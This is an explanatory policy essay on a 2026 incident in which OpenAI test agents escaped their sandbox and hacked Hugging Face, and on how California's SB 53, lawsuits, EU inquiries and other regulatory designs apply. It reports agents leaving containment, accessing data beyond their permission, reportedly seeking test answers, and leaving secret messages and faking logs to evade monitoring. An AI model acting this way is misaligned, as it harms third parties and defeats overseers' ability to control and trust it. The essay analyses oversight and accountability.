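In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and works through a task with little human direction. California's safety plan law, SB 53, had been in force for six months, so officials had to decide what it required after a real failure.

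### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, because those filters would have hidden what the models could do. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Nobody told them to attack another company. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

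Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July and promised a review with outside advisers. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw models reach the internet during testing in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a summary of OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

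### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused neither. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer.

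Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against each part of that definition.

- **The model must use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A report by METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later found that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This condition now looks much easier to meet.
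- **It must do so outside a test designed to provoke the deception.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's evaluation as excluded for this reason. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply.
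- **The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage. On the other hand, within weeks of the attack OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. An official could reasonably have seen the July attack as a sign of the same danger.

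Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their findings, so the state's answer rested on much less evidence than is available now. The definition makes this likely to happen again, because a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether its model deceived anyone, and until then it can say that it has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce that kind of information.

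The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible for an ordinary data breach, but agents acting outside their developer's control are close to the danger the act was written to address. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would not have required a report either. The state might have learned something from SB 53's confidential summaries of internal risk, but only if OpenAI had already assessed the May warning as a catastrophic risk.

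California therefore depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face to disclose the attack voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own soon afterwards. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was "actually complying with SB 53".

### Whether OpenAI's own plan required a halt

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of any model at the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

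Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought the July models appeared to qualify. Johnson also acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree, because the flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough. That defence works only against the first definition. Under the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was not new or that Hugging Face was not well defended.

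Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models had reached the Critical level, and the company did not say. It paused work on Astra in August, weeks after the attack.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was that the model could not work independently for long periods. The July agents worked for days, so OpenAI would struggle to use the same argument to explain why its safeguards against deceptive models were missing or had failed.

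Nolan calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary, which overlooks the duty in SB 53 to follow a published safety plan. But this duty may not cover the promise to halt. A court might treat OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework as the company's only plan under the act, or it might include the Preparedness Framework too. Under the narrower reading, OpenAI could have broken its most important safety promise without violating the act.

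### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the act. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

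The company proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. A model's conduct would count if it could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems, because that attack, which California later described in its lawsuit, involved no third party. It might also leave out a May incident in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website, unless they could have reached confidential information there.

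Arnold and Llerena would go much further. They want developers to report any theft of a model or loss of control, even if it does no harm, along with unexpected events that reveal a dangerous ability or a security failure. To limit the burden, a company could report most of these events periodically and send only a short notice while it was still dealing with an emergency. A state agency could adjust the rules and demand details. This seems the better design, because a regulator has to hear about an incident before it can investigate, and it can ignore trivial reports.

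OpenAI's request may also have served its commercial interests. The company said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the concern that smaller competitors would find those costs harder to bear. That concern is a reason to set a high revenue threshold, but a weak reason not to monitor a test that could harm other companies.

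### The subpoenas and the lawsuit

California had to use its general investigative powers to learn more. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to OpenAI in August for more details, and Alabama's served a subpoena that month, according to CyberScoop.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

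The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, but they allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to alleging a breach of the duty to follow a safety plan. But an internal policy and a plan published under SB 53 may be different documents, so proving this allegation would not necessarily prove a breach of the act.

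These older laws suit the case better in some ways. Bonta does not have to show that anyone died or that OpenAI's conduct met the definition of a critical safety incident. The state can also ask for more than fines, and it wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The fines could vary enormously depending on how the court counted violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation, and there were a million of them, the total could be up to $5 billion.

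OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state, however, accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI is right that the problem is widespread, but that would not excuse the company if the court found that it had ignored warnings or misled its customers.

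The suit also depends partly on what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring and secure test environments. If OpenAI had said less, the state would have a weaker deception claim, though the nuisance claim would remain. A law that makes companies describe their safeguards can therefore help officials even when nobody enforces it directly.

Four non-profit groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law that month. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for court orders against the companies, arguing that none has a realistic plan for preventing further harm. The state's case is narrower, and the evidence of specific warnings at OpenAI should make it easier to prove.

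### The European inquiries

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

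Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these tests, because the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. OpenAI's more capable model was unreleased, and The Next Web notes that it carried out most of the July attack.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached the real world. But lawmakers probably meant that exception for planned trials, not for a laboratory test that went wrong, and no court has settled the question.

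OpenAI also signed the European Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But a voluntary code cannot extend the AI Act to what the Act exempts. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's power to evaluate models and impose large fines would be of little use against the most capable models while they remain inside a company.

### What the other approaches would have required

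No American state had an audit duty, a licensing system or a special strict liability rule in force for frontier AI in July 2026. The comparison below is therefore reasoning about how such laws would probably have applied, not evidence that they would have worked.

One case also cannot show which approach prevents the most harm. In this attack the damage was small, the victim noticed it and the company admitted responsibility. Different laws could work better against an undetected theft of model weights, or a criminal's use of a released model to make a weapon. Hindsight also makes it easy to think of the one condition that would have stopped this attack.

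| Approach | Before the attack | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan mandate, as in SB 53 | OpenAI publishes a plan and follows it | No special duty unless the plan contains one | Probably no report, but a possible fine if OpenAI broke its plan |
| Yearly procedural audit | An auditor checks whether staff followed the plan | Nothing | The next audit examines any breach of the plan |
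| Licence to release a model | Nothing for a model that stays inside the company | Nothing | The regulator can delay or refuse the release |
| Licence to train a model | The regulator approves the security and monitoring of tests | OpenAI must stop the test if it detects an escape | The regulator can suspend permission |
| Strict liability | No fixed duty, but a financial reason to take care | No fixed duty, but a financial reason to limit the damage | OpenAI pays for losses that the law recognises |

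State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Calvin told Mission Local that the bill's mandatory audits and its duty to take additional measures could have helped companies prevent such incidents. They may be right about the bill as a whole, but the audits alone would probably not have stopped this attack. About six weeks passed between the first warning in late May and the attack, so an auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had about a one in nine chance of arriving in that period. The auditor would also have had to notice the warning and persuade OpenAI to act on it.

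An audit would have been more useful after the attack. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to study the agents' behaviour, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded to the warnings. An auditor under the Illinois rules could demand the records reasonably necessary to check whether OpenAI had followed its plan. If the plan promised to act on alerts, the auditor could have asked who saw the June alert and why the test continued.

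Even then, a yearly audit of procedures would not fully explain why the agents behaved as they did. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Illinois does not require such investigations, but a state could require one after any serious incident without auditing every company more often.

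Requiring a licence to release a model would have done little to prevent the attack, because it happened during testing, which the licence would not cover. The requirement might even lead to more tests of this kind, since a regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model is will often ask the developer to test it without its normal safeguards, as OpenAI was doing.

A licence to train or test a model would have had the best chance of stopping the attack. The regulator could have required OpenAI to prove that its test environment was secure, to monitor the agents continuously and to stop if any of them reached the internet. The regulator probably would not have found the flaw that let the agents out, because OpenAI had not found it either. But a rule to stop after an escape would have applied in late May, whatever the cause. OpenAI already had a suitable monitoring tool. CyberScoop reports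 that OpenAI's automatic review system flagged many of the models' dangerous actions when the company later ran it on records from the attack.

This assumes that the company would have obeyed the condition and the regulator would have enforced it. An AI regulator that learned in May of an escape that had hurt nobody might have allowed the tests to continue while OpenAI worked on a fix. The Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, which was a much clearer warning.

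Strict liability fits the facts of the attack unusually well. OpenAI was running the models on its own systems, so it could not argue that it had only sold a dangerous product to somebody else. Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But the warnings in May and June would already give Hugging Face a fairly strong negligence case, so strict liability would add less than it would if the developer had taken every known precaution. The rule that limits claims for purely financial loss might still restrict what Hugging Face could recover, unless legislators changed that too.

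The sums involved would probably have been too small to change OpenAI's behaviour. Suppose the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million, and stopping the tests in May would have cost OpenAI $100 million in delays. Even if OpenAI had been certain that the attack would happen and that it would have to pay, it would have saved money by continuing.

Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages is meant for small accidents like this one, which reveal a much larger danger. If a jury decided that running such agents carried a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the award would be $100 million, enough to match the cost of the delay. The US Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times the actual loss would reduce it to $45 million. A jury that agreed with Arnold and Llerena that the attack was far removed from mass harm might put the chance at 0.0001% and award only $1 million. The facts of the attack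 are much better known than those of most AI incidents, but a jury still could not determine from them which estimate to use.
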